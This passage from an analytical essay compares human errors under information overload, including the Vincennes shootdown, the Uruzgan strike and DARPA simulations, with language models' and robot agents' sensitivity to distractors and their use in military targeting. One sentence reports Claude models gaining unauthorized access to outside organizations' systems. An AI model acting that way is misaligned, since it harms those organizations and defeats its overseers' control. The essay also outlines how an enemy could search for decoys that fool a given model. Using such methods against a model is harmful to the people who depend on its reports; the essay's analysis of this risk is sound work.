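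On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the operators' consoles could show at each moment.

The Vincennes had been in a gun battle with small Iranian boats for four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Distances in the table are in nautical miles, and times are GMT.

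| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft with a civilian code, 47 miles away | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", following standing guidance for flights from Iran |
| 06:50 | Civilian code only, climbing through 6,000 feet | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | Asked to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer suggested an airliner |
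| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, still climbing | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, still climbing | Began, late in this minute, to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The first missile hit |

The report that Flight 655 was an F-14 probably began with a transponder reply from another aircraft. A transponder is a radio that answers a radar signal with a code, and Flight 655's sent a civilian code throughout. The officer in charge of identification was using a separate device that picked up replies from a distance he had to set by hand. He left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military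 aircraft on the ground. Answering a question about Lincoln's birth with his son's birthday is the same kind of error, because the answer is the right kind of fact but about the wrong person.

A second source of confusion was the airliner's track number, which changed from 4474 to 4131 when the Vincennes exchanged data with another ship. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds, when the friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification officer later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The investigators ruled out a fault in which the data link gave two aircraft the same number. The mistaken speed may still have come from an operator typing the old number and reading the friendly aircraft's speed.

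Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported that the airliner was descending. It climbed until the missiles hit it, and the operator who reported the descent had the correct altitude on his console. The investigators suggest that he may have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. Three other crew members supported his report, but they may only have heard him say it, which is the situation Clausewitz warned about.

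The captain, Will Rogers, depended on these spoken reports because the large screens he was watching could not show altitude as it changed. His own screen was showing the boats. The officer advising him on air threats had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it.

### How far the investigators blamed overload

The investigators asked two Navy medical specialists why the testimony and tapes disagreed, and concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the operator believed that an F-14 was approaching, he may have perceived what he expected an attacking F-14 to do, which the specialists called "scenario fulfillment".

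Overload is less prominent. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, recommended testing how peak overload and stress affect crews. The investigators also blamed the shortage of time, since Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. They criticized procedure too, because the officer advising Rogers also had to radio headquarters, which left him less able to judge the aircraft himself. An inexperienced officer had taken over the adviser's usual post and, in the last minute, pressed "engage" four times while his console was prompting him to select a weapon.

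Rogers later listed 16 things he had considered. Investigators found that two of them, the military code and the descent, contradicted the ship's own data. Most of the others were true and consistent with the plane being an airliner, such as the warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend and the lack of any reply by radio. The two false reports were therefore the most damaging, and the volume of other work mattered mainly because it kept Rogers from checking them.

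The reviewers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it had been decisive, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because the crew would have kept treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile. But the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. All of them were American officers judging an American crew, and they cleared the crew of culpable conduct and held Iran at least partly responsible. Their generous view of the decision therefore needs more caution than the data from the tapes.

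A nearby ship, the Sides, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew remembered identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight and telling their superior, who did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to him. He had less to do than Rogers but was also in less danger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of overload from those of fear.

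At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* described the error as a misreading of the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing. As part of the remedy, the Chairman proposed changing the display so that the large screen showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and crucial information was separated from the rest. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a change to the harness rather than to the model.

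### The Uruzgan strike

The strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 unfolded over hours. American special forces and Afghan troops were operating near the village of Khod when a Predator drone began following three vehicles before dawn. Analysts in Florida watched the same video as the drone's crew in Nevada and sent them typed observations.

The analysts reported seeing children, but the crew doubted the report. In later messages, the children were described as adolescents and the group as mostly men of fighting age. After daybreak, the ground commander approved a strike and American helicopters fired on the vehicles. The passengers were civilians. The US inquiry put the number killed at up to 23.

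Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed people and procedure. He found that the Predator crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting had deprived the ground commander of vital information, and that two command posts had failed to give the commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

The claim that overload was an underlying cause came mainly from Air Force and Army officials, as Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel of the *New York Times* reported in January 2011 in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*. The crew had been monitoring the video while exchanging typed messages and radio calls. Overload is a plausible cause, but the crew noticed the reports of children and argued about them. Overload better explains why a crew would miss a message than why it would read one and discount it. Expectation is a better explanation for discounting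 a message, and the crew had hours to correct that error.

### The DARPA command experiments

Simulated battles can show how often commanders misread good information, whereas accidents can't, because nobody investigates the days when commanders read it correctly. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes two series of simulated battles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran between 2004 and 2008.

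The first, called MDC2, tested a proposed army of light vehicles that would rely on sensors more than armour. US soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles filled with information displays and fought military professionals, who played the enemy and chose their own moves. Software simulated the movement, sensors and weapons. Researchers recorded what was actually happening, what the soldiers' sensors had detected, and what the soldiers had understood, judging by their words and actions. The researchers could then tell whether soldiers had lacked information or misunderstood it.

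Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They often dismissed or misread correct reports and overestimated how complete their information was. They slowed down to collect more information when they overestimated the enemy, and moved into close contact with too little information when they underestimated it. Over half of their decisions were about obtaining information. They often didn't know which areas their sensors had failed to cover, which exposed them to ambushes.

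Consulting others did not reliably help commanders. In one experiment with seven episodes of collaboration, three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted him from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake. Seven episodes are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

Kott and colleagues attribute much of the misunderstanding to belief persistence, the tendency to keep a view after evidence contradicts it. They don't show that the amount of information was the cause. The side with the information advantage tended to win, and better understanding was also associated with better results. The experiments therefore support giving commanders more information, even though the commanders used it badly.

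The second series, RAID, came closest to comparing people and software directly. Commanders fought an insurgent-like enemy in a simulated city. A human staff estimated where the enemy was and what it would do next in half of the games, and an automated tool did so in the other half. The researchers scored each estimate by the distance between an enemy unit's estimated and true positions, and the tool's errors were smaller on average.

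The data therefore already contained the information needed for a better estimate. The staff tended to assume the enemy would follow a familiar pattern and to discount evidence that it had changed its methods. The language models that subtracted the five small kiwis may have made a similar mistake by applying a pattern that usually works.

The tool was not a language model, and its designers built it for this narrow kind of battle. Kott and colleagues do not report the number of games or the size of the difference. The result shows that software can beat a competent staff at working out the situation from cluttered data, but not that a general-purpose model would.

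### Guiding a commander's attention

In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026) tested one way to help an overloaded commander. Their 35 participants were military cadets and student veterans at an American university. Working in a simulated command centre with three large wall screens and a tabletop display, each participant used nine drones, a surveillance aircraft and an air-strike team to protect a convoy. Twice in each trial, the researchers took the participant away to solve unrelated problems, then returned them to an urgent decision.

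An eye tracker monitored where the participant looked on the main map. If they missed an important event, such as the loss of a drone, or failed to act on it, the system drew their attention to it. It used only visual cues, such as a blinking red box, in one trial and added a beep and a spoken message in the other. Every participant did both trials, in varying order. Half of the 100-point score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on speed and 15% on reporting late air strikes.

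Participants scored 8.8 points higher with sound when the analysis adjusted for their gaze patterns. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from almost zero to about 18 points (p = 0.049). The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose which measures to keep, and this tends to make the remaining effects look more certain than they are.

The clearer result is that participants spotted 64.3% of major events without help in the trial with sound, compared with 45.8% in the other trial. The sound played only after a lapse, so it must have made them more alert to later events. But the system had to step in just as often in both trials, because participants did not always act on the events they noticed. Jei and colleagues infer that noticing more did not lead to faster decisions, and suggest that the system should also recommend what to do.

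This experiment had no trial without guidance, so it compares two kinds of guidance and can't show how much either one helps. The same group's earlier experiment found that visual guidance improved performance. Neither result shows how experienced commanders would respond.

### The inverted U

Researchers often describe information overload by saying that decision quality follows an upside-down U as the amount of information increases. People decide badly with too little information, and more improves their decisions up to a point. Beyond that point, they lose track of priorities, forget what they read earlier and decide worse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) traces this curve to a 2004 review by Eppler and Mengis.

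A limit on reading time isn't enough to make decisions worse as more reports arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander can read 20 reports before deciding, and that 5 of the first 20 matter. If 80 more arrive with the same proportion of useful ones and he reads 20 of the 100 at random, he will still read about 5 that matter, so the extra reports do no harm. If all 80 are irrelevant, he will read only one that matters on average. Decisions get worse when the added material is less useful than the original material, or when sorting it takes time that he needs for reading.

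Performance plausibly declines at very high loads, but the evidence for a general curve is weaker than its popularity suggests. Figliè and colleagues note that no instrument measures overload directly and that overload depends strongly on context. Researchers often infer it from how people perform. If they identify overload by a fall in performance, the claim that overload lowers performance is partly true by definition, and they can't predict where performance will peak.

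The curve's shape comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which began with experiments on mice and concerned arousal rather than information. Jei and colleagues also report inverted U-curves, but for how often and how regularly participants looked back at the same parts of the screen. They interpret these curves as a sign that gathering too much or too little information is harmful, but they did not vary the amount of information, and one of the two curves had disappeared by the second trial.

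Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot and set them three tasks. They made the tasks increasingly complex by raising the number of pieces of information a decision required. The chatbot reduced the effort people reported and saved time on the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither interface consistently led to more accurate decisions.

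Language models in the long-context tests showed no initial improvement as text was added, because the prompt always contained the passage with the answer and researchers added only material that could not help. A fair comparison with people would have to add a mix of useful and useless reports.

### People solving problems with irrelevant information

The closest human counterpart to the soap problem comes from research on children. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers into an answer. They had learned that school problems can be solved using the numbers given, and the same habit may also explain the models' errors.

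That problem has no answer, so it tests the habit more than the ability to ignore a distractor. Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999) came closer to testing that ability by comparing children who were good and poor at arithmetic word problems. The poor solvers remembered less of the relevant information and more of the irrelevant information. Hoyer, Rebok and Sved (1979) gave adults non-arithmetic problems and found that adding irrelevant information hurt older adults' performance more than younger adults'.

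People therefore share this weakness, and its severity varies among people as it does among models. It is unknown whether people or models are affected more, because neither GSM-IC nor GSM-NoOp includes human scores. An attentive adult with no deadline would surely do better on the soap problem than the 2022 models did. Current models would be harder to beat, since Claude Opus 4.6 showed no measurable loss on the audited clauses.

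### People and models compared

| Condition | People | Language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusable material | The Vincennes crew credited the airliner with another aircraft's code | Similar distractors usually do more harm than unrelated ones | Shared |
| Volume | They run out of time to read | They can take in whole documents at once, but similar passages can lower accuracy | Different |
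| Disordered presentation | The captain's screens did not show the altitude | Small models lost accuracy on CogLoadBench when its authors shuffled the statements | Shared |
| A second task | The captain was directing a gun battle | Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on a problem after solving unrelated ones | Shared |
| Time pressure | Rogers had under a minute for the final decision | Tests limit time or steps, but events don't move on while the model works | Untested |
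| Fear | Stress may have distorted what operators perceived | They have no bodily stress response | Different |
| Fatigue | Crist named it as a likely factor on the Vincennes | Their abilities don't decline over a long shift | Different |
| Asking again | They can recheck, but often don't under pressure | Agents can reopen files and repeat searches | Untested |

With four added documents, a typical prompt in *MUDDLE* was very roughly 90,000 tokens, or perhaps 67,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about four and a half hours to read it once. The three models lost at most about 6 percentage points with that much added text. A person with five minutes could only sample the prompt, so a model that loses a few points to clutter may still be far more useful than an unaided reader.

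Of the problems that people and models may share, disordered presentation has the weakest evidence. The altitude display on the Vincennes is a single case, and CogLoadBench tested only small models. But both people and models have to assemble scattered facts before they can use them, and either can make mistakes in that extra step.

Rogers left the air picture to another officer. A harness can similarly give each task to a separate copy of the model, with only the relevant material in its context. But Rogers then received a confident summary that nobody had checked, and an AI agent that reads only another agent's summary would run the same risk.

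For an agent, a context full of old results is partly equivalent to fatigue. The harness can clear that context in seconds, while a tired officer needs sleep. But clearing it may discard information the agent still needs.

A model's lack of fear doesn't protect it from errors in frightened people's reports. The operator on the Vincennes was reportedly shouting by the end, and an agent reading a transcript of his reports would see the same false claim that the aircraft was descending, repeated with growing urgency. The urgency might not make the agent more likely to accept the claim. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer when the other assistants claimed to be absolutely certain, but nobody has run the same test with reports of an attack.

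Seeking more information helps only if someone asks the right question. The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly challenged the airliner by radio, but its pilots were probably not listening to the distress frequency. Someone could have read the altitude from a console in a moment. An agent could check just as quickly if its harness gave it access to the data, but it would first have to doubt the report.

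## AI agents with real-world inputs, and what they suggest for combat

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected nearly everything the models read, which nobody does in an ordinary room or on a battlefield. Few tests in such settings include a version of the same task without distractions, so they show how often agents fail but rarely show how many failures distraction causes.

### A robot that fetches butter

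In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), Andon Labs let language models control a small wheeled robot in an office. Each model received camera images and a map, could exchange messages with people, and chose actions such as driving forward or going to a point on the map. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance also operated the robot with the same tools.

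| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pickup | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short legs | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
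| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Of these tasks, choosing the right package comes closest to testing distraction. The butter was in a paper bag with a label about keeping food cold, next to a cardboard box and a box of soda cans. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected the paper bag, turned to get a better view, lost track of where it was and gave up. That counts as a failure, but the other packages hadn't misled it.

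Andon Labs adds that the robot kept driving off the stairs when staff asked it to clean the office. The robot mostly had trouble with space and people rather than with irrelevant material. Five attempts per task are too few to rank the models, but the gap of more than 50 points between the models and people is too large to be chance. All the models date from 2025.

### Newer models and robot bodies

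Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine newer models on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models scored 45% to 48% on average, mostly from partial credit, and seldom finished a task. They usually identified the right next step, but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

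The bowl task tested how models handle an ambiguous sensor. The gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held the thin wall of a bowl or nothing at all. The five stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each finished the task in at least 70% of its attempts. The weaker models often misread the sensor and gripped a bowl again when they already held it, and none finished the task in more than 25% of its attempts. Trying to lift the bowl gave the stronger models new evidence, which they would not have gotten from general suspicion of the sensor.

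The record average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. But a score of 48% can double only once more, and four months is a short period for a trend.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual actions by GPT-6 Astra on twelve sets of robot-arm tasks, many of them simulated. Before each action, the model stated what it was trying to do. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra then judged whether the action had worked and, if not, why. Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved a different object, category or order from the one the model had stated.

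This is some evidence against distraction, but the 0.2% leaves out mistakes that the model made before it stated its intention. If a decoy led the model to say it would pick up the wrong cup, and the model then picked it up, the action would match the stated intention and would not be counted.

Clutter caused more collisions. The model recovered from 57.7% of its failures by the end of the attempt. However, in 9.5% of the failed grasps, it went on lifting or carrying an object it had already lost, even though the cameras could show that the gripper was empty.

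In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models completed none of 25 realistic simulated tasks. On an easier set, success fell as the robot gained more independent ways to move, which suggests that controlling the robot's body was a bigger obstacle than clutter.

Models do much better when the work is mostly software. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog by itself. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the trial at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. The newer model finished four tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera, in under 10 minutes. A team of employees with help from the older Claude had taken 181 minutes, and a team without it had taken 361.

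The employees struggled to choose among several plausible ways to reach the robot dog's sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly found the best one. But the employees were not robotics experts, and Opus 4.7 could not control the dog well enough to push a beach ball back to the start.

### Irrelevant objects and text in images

A camera in the field captures everything in front of it, whether or not it is relevant. The closest laboratory equivalent is an experiment that adds irrelevant things to a picture and compares a model's answers with and without them.

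*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* used 506 pictures with questions about mathematics, charts, everyday scenes and other subjects. An image generator added an irrelevant object or a true but irrelevant piece of text to each picture, and people checked that the right answer had not changed.

| Model | Original pictures | With the distractor | Points lost |
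|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no reasoning training | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built from it | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning training | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than the models they came from. But blur, noise and simulated weather hurt both kinds about equally, so the reasoning versions' extra weakness is to the picture's content rather than its clarity. GPT-5 answered 18 fewer of the 506 questions correctly, a relative drop of about 4%.

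Most reasoning models also mentioned the distractor more often. The original Qwen2.5 model mentioned it in 19.0% of its answers. Four of the five reasoning models built from it mentioned it in 21.9% to 31.4%, and the fifth matched the original. For Qwen3, the rate rose only from 37.5% to 38.9%. Longer answers have more room to mention anything, which may explain part of the increase. But wrong answers that mentioned the distractor were also more common in every reasoning version, as would happen if the models sometimes used an irrelevant object as evidence in their extra reasoning.

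Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added one to four distractors to each picture and varied how they related to the main object. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the task was to name the main object, the most harmful distractors were things that usually go with a different kind of object, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle. A bird cage beside a bird did little or no harm. More distractors and larger ones lowered accuracy further.

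Irrelevant sentences in the question made the models reason for longer, but objects added to the picture did not. A developer who used unusually long reasoning as a warning sign would therefore miss many errors caused by those objects. Asking the models to focus on the main object's features recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Neither experiment used video. An agent with a moving camera could look again from another angle, which should help it. But an enemy might place objects to defeat a particular model, which nobody did in either experiment.

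### Project Maven's image recognition

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Its early software consisted of image-recognition models, which learn from labelled pictures to mark certain kinds of object. These models don't follow written instructions or reason in words, so their record is weak evidence of how a language model would handle contradictory reports.

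Reports conflict on how accurate Project Maven's software was. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that it identified objects with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

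Both figures could be true if they measure different things. Suppose there are 100 vehicles in view, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. Neither account defines accuracy precisely enough to tell whether the two figures differ for this reason.

Performance depended heavily on surroundings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

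Failing to recognize a person when the background changes resembles distraction, because the background is irrelevant to whether something is a person. But jungle and snow can also hide people, and few training pictures show a tank without a turret. The reports don't separate these causes. More labelled pictures of the new conditions might recover much of the lost accuracy, though training one model could take 10,000 of them.

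In one set of reported tests, analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. But the software can detect things people miss. Kraus writes that during one raid in its early years, Maven marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

### Language models in military targeting

Maven has since grown into a system for choosing targets. Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026) reports that it combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence from troops, and shortens the process between detection and strike from hours to seconds. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system takes in more than 179 data feeds and could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These models include Anthropic's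 Claude.

These figures measure output and don't show how many of the 5,000 were correct or how often a language model misread a report. Maven's reported use in 2026, in the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, doesn't show this either, since a campaign can succeed despite many mistaken targets.

Manson also warns that commanders are losing the ability to check what the system gives them. At 5,000 targets a day, one arrives every 17 seconds. If a proper check took five minutes, checking every target would take about 52 people working eight-hour shifts each day. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."), and a person who does that is no longer a safeguard against distraction.

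Public information is limited. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast about the fighting in Iran, the host, Jon Bateman, complained that the US government won't explain how its military AI systems work, or whether they work at all. Most of the details above come from Manson's reporting, so publications that repeat them don't independently confirm them. None of these accounts compares a language model's military judgments with and without irrelevant material.

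### The case that war will confuse AI agents

Few of the reports a headquarters receives in combat are plainly irrelevant. Most concern other vehicles, other villages or the same village yesterday, which makes them hard distractors, the kind that did the most harm in most of the experiments with documents. An agent that works for hours also accumulates old reports in its context unless the harness removes them.

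In war, jamming, broken sensors and lost connections are friction rather than distraction, but they take away an agent's means of checking a doubtful report. War also limits the time available for checking. The robots could lift the bowl to test their grip because the bowl stayed where it was, but an agent checking whether a vehicle is armed may not get an answer before the vehicle fires.

Unfamiliar conditions make these problems worse. Developers can train a model on past wars, but the next one may have different weapons, weather and tactics. Maven's results in the Philippines show how much a change of country can reduce accuracy, at least for image recognition.

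The largest difference between combat and the laboratory is that an enemy searches for inputs that confuse a given model. Suppose only one in 1,000 possible decoys works, and the enemy can test decoys on a copy of the model. After 3,000 independent tries, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. An average error rate measured on ordinary clutter is then a poor estimate of the error rate in combat, because the enemy will repeatedly use the rare input that works.

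Such a search needs feedback. An enemy with a copy of the model can get it privately and with little effort. Without a copy, the enemy has to try decoys in the field and guess from the other side's behaviour whether they worked. A decoy that works on a computer may also fail when someone builds it from wood and paint and a drone views it from an unexpected angle.

Decoys that work on one model don't always work on others. The passage about Willie Nelson's song misled one model completely and another hardly at all, so a defender could make a stock of decoys useless by changing models. But the defender would first have to know that the decoys were working. When a decoy succeeds, the model's report is confident and looks ordinary, and the defender may discover the mistake only after a strike.

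### The case that AI agents will cope

The opposing argument is that an army would never give a model everything at once. A harness can discard reports from the wrong place or time before the model sees them. It can give one copy of the model the radio traffic, another the drone video and a third the maps, so that no copy has to read everything. Software can also compare every report with the sensor data, a check that could have corrected the Vincennes crew's report that the airliner was descending.

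AI agents also only need to do better than the people who would otherwise do the work, and the human commanders in DARPA's simulated battles often misread correct reports.

Evidence from untidy digital work supports this. Opus 4.7 set up an unfamiliar robot far faster than people did. Anthropic has also reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems, which nobody had simplified for them. These incidents show that real digital clutter doesn't always stop an agent, though they don't give a success rate.

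Finally, models are improving quickly. Less than a year separated the Claude model that could not connect to the robot dog from the one that did so in minutes.

Each of these advantages has a limit. A filter can discard an important report, and an agent that distrusts every cue will reject true warnings. Comparison with sensor data helps only while the sensors are reliable, and an enemy will try to deceive or jam them. Better models will also help the enemy design decoys.

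A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it proposes more targets. For example, a hypothetical system that proposes 1,000 targets a day and gets 5% wrong makes 50 mistakes, while one that proposes 5,000 and gets 2% wrong makes 100. Whether the second system does less harm depends on how many of the targets an army strikes and how well people check them.

A fair comparison of agents with people also has to include officers who have the same filters, alarms and sensor comparisons, since an army rarely has to choose between an agent and an unaided officer.

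### Eleven copies and one distractor

Using many copies is an attractive way to cross-check because copies of a model are cheap. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If any distractor that fools one copy fools them all, the majority is right only as often as a single copy, which is 70% of the time.

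Real copies will probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a distractor fools every copy in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each copy is right 87.5% of the time and errors are independent across copies, so each copy is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Errors among the copies | One copy right | Majority of 11 right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 92% |
| Shared in 20% of cases, otherwise independent | 70% | 80% |
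| Always shared | 70% | 70% |

In the middle case, even a million copies could not raise the result above 80%. An enemy searching for decoys is trying to increase the share of cases in which every copy fails together.

Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% by taking a vote among 20 answers, so the errors were not all shared. But some were, because a majority would have been right about 97% of the time if the errors had been independent.

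Related models share errors too. In the experiment with 506 pictures, a distractor misled both a reasoning model and the model it came from on roughly 6% of the pictures that both had got right without it. If their errors were independent, both would have been misled on only about 2%. Both figures are estimates from averages over six pairs of models. Identical copies would presumably share more of their errors, since their training is the same.

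Models from different makers may work better for majority voting, but their results aren't independent either. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models the same 157 planning tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. All ten solved 8 of the tasks, and only one or two solved each of another 39. If the results had been independent, the models' overall scores would imply almost no tasks solved by all ten and only about ten solved by one or two. The models tended to succeed and fail together, probably because some tasks were harder. On tasks that only one or two models solve, a majority vote may discard the right answer.

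Huang and colleagues also found that a model's review of its own work could turn correct judgments into wrong ones. Checking a judgment against a different kind of evidence is better than getting another opinion on the same evidence. Every copy of a model that is given the drone video may mistake a wooden tank for a real one, but an infrared camera could show that it has no engine heat. A human reviewer can also add an independent check, but only by looking at the evidence rather than the model's summary.
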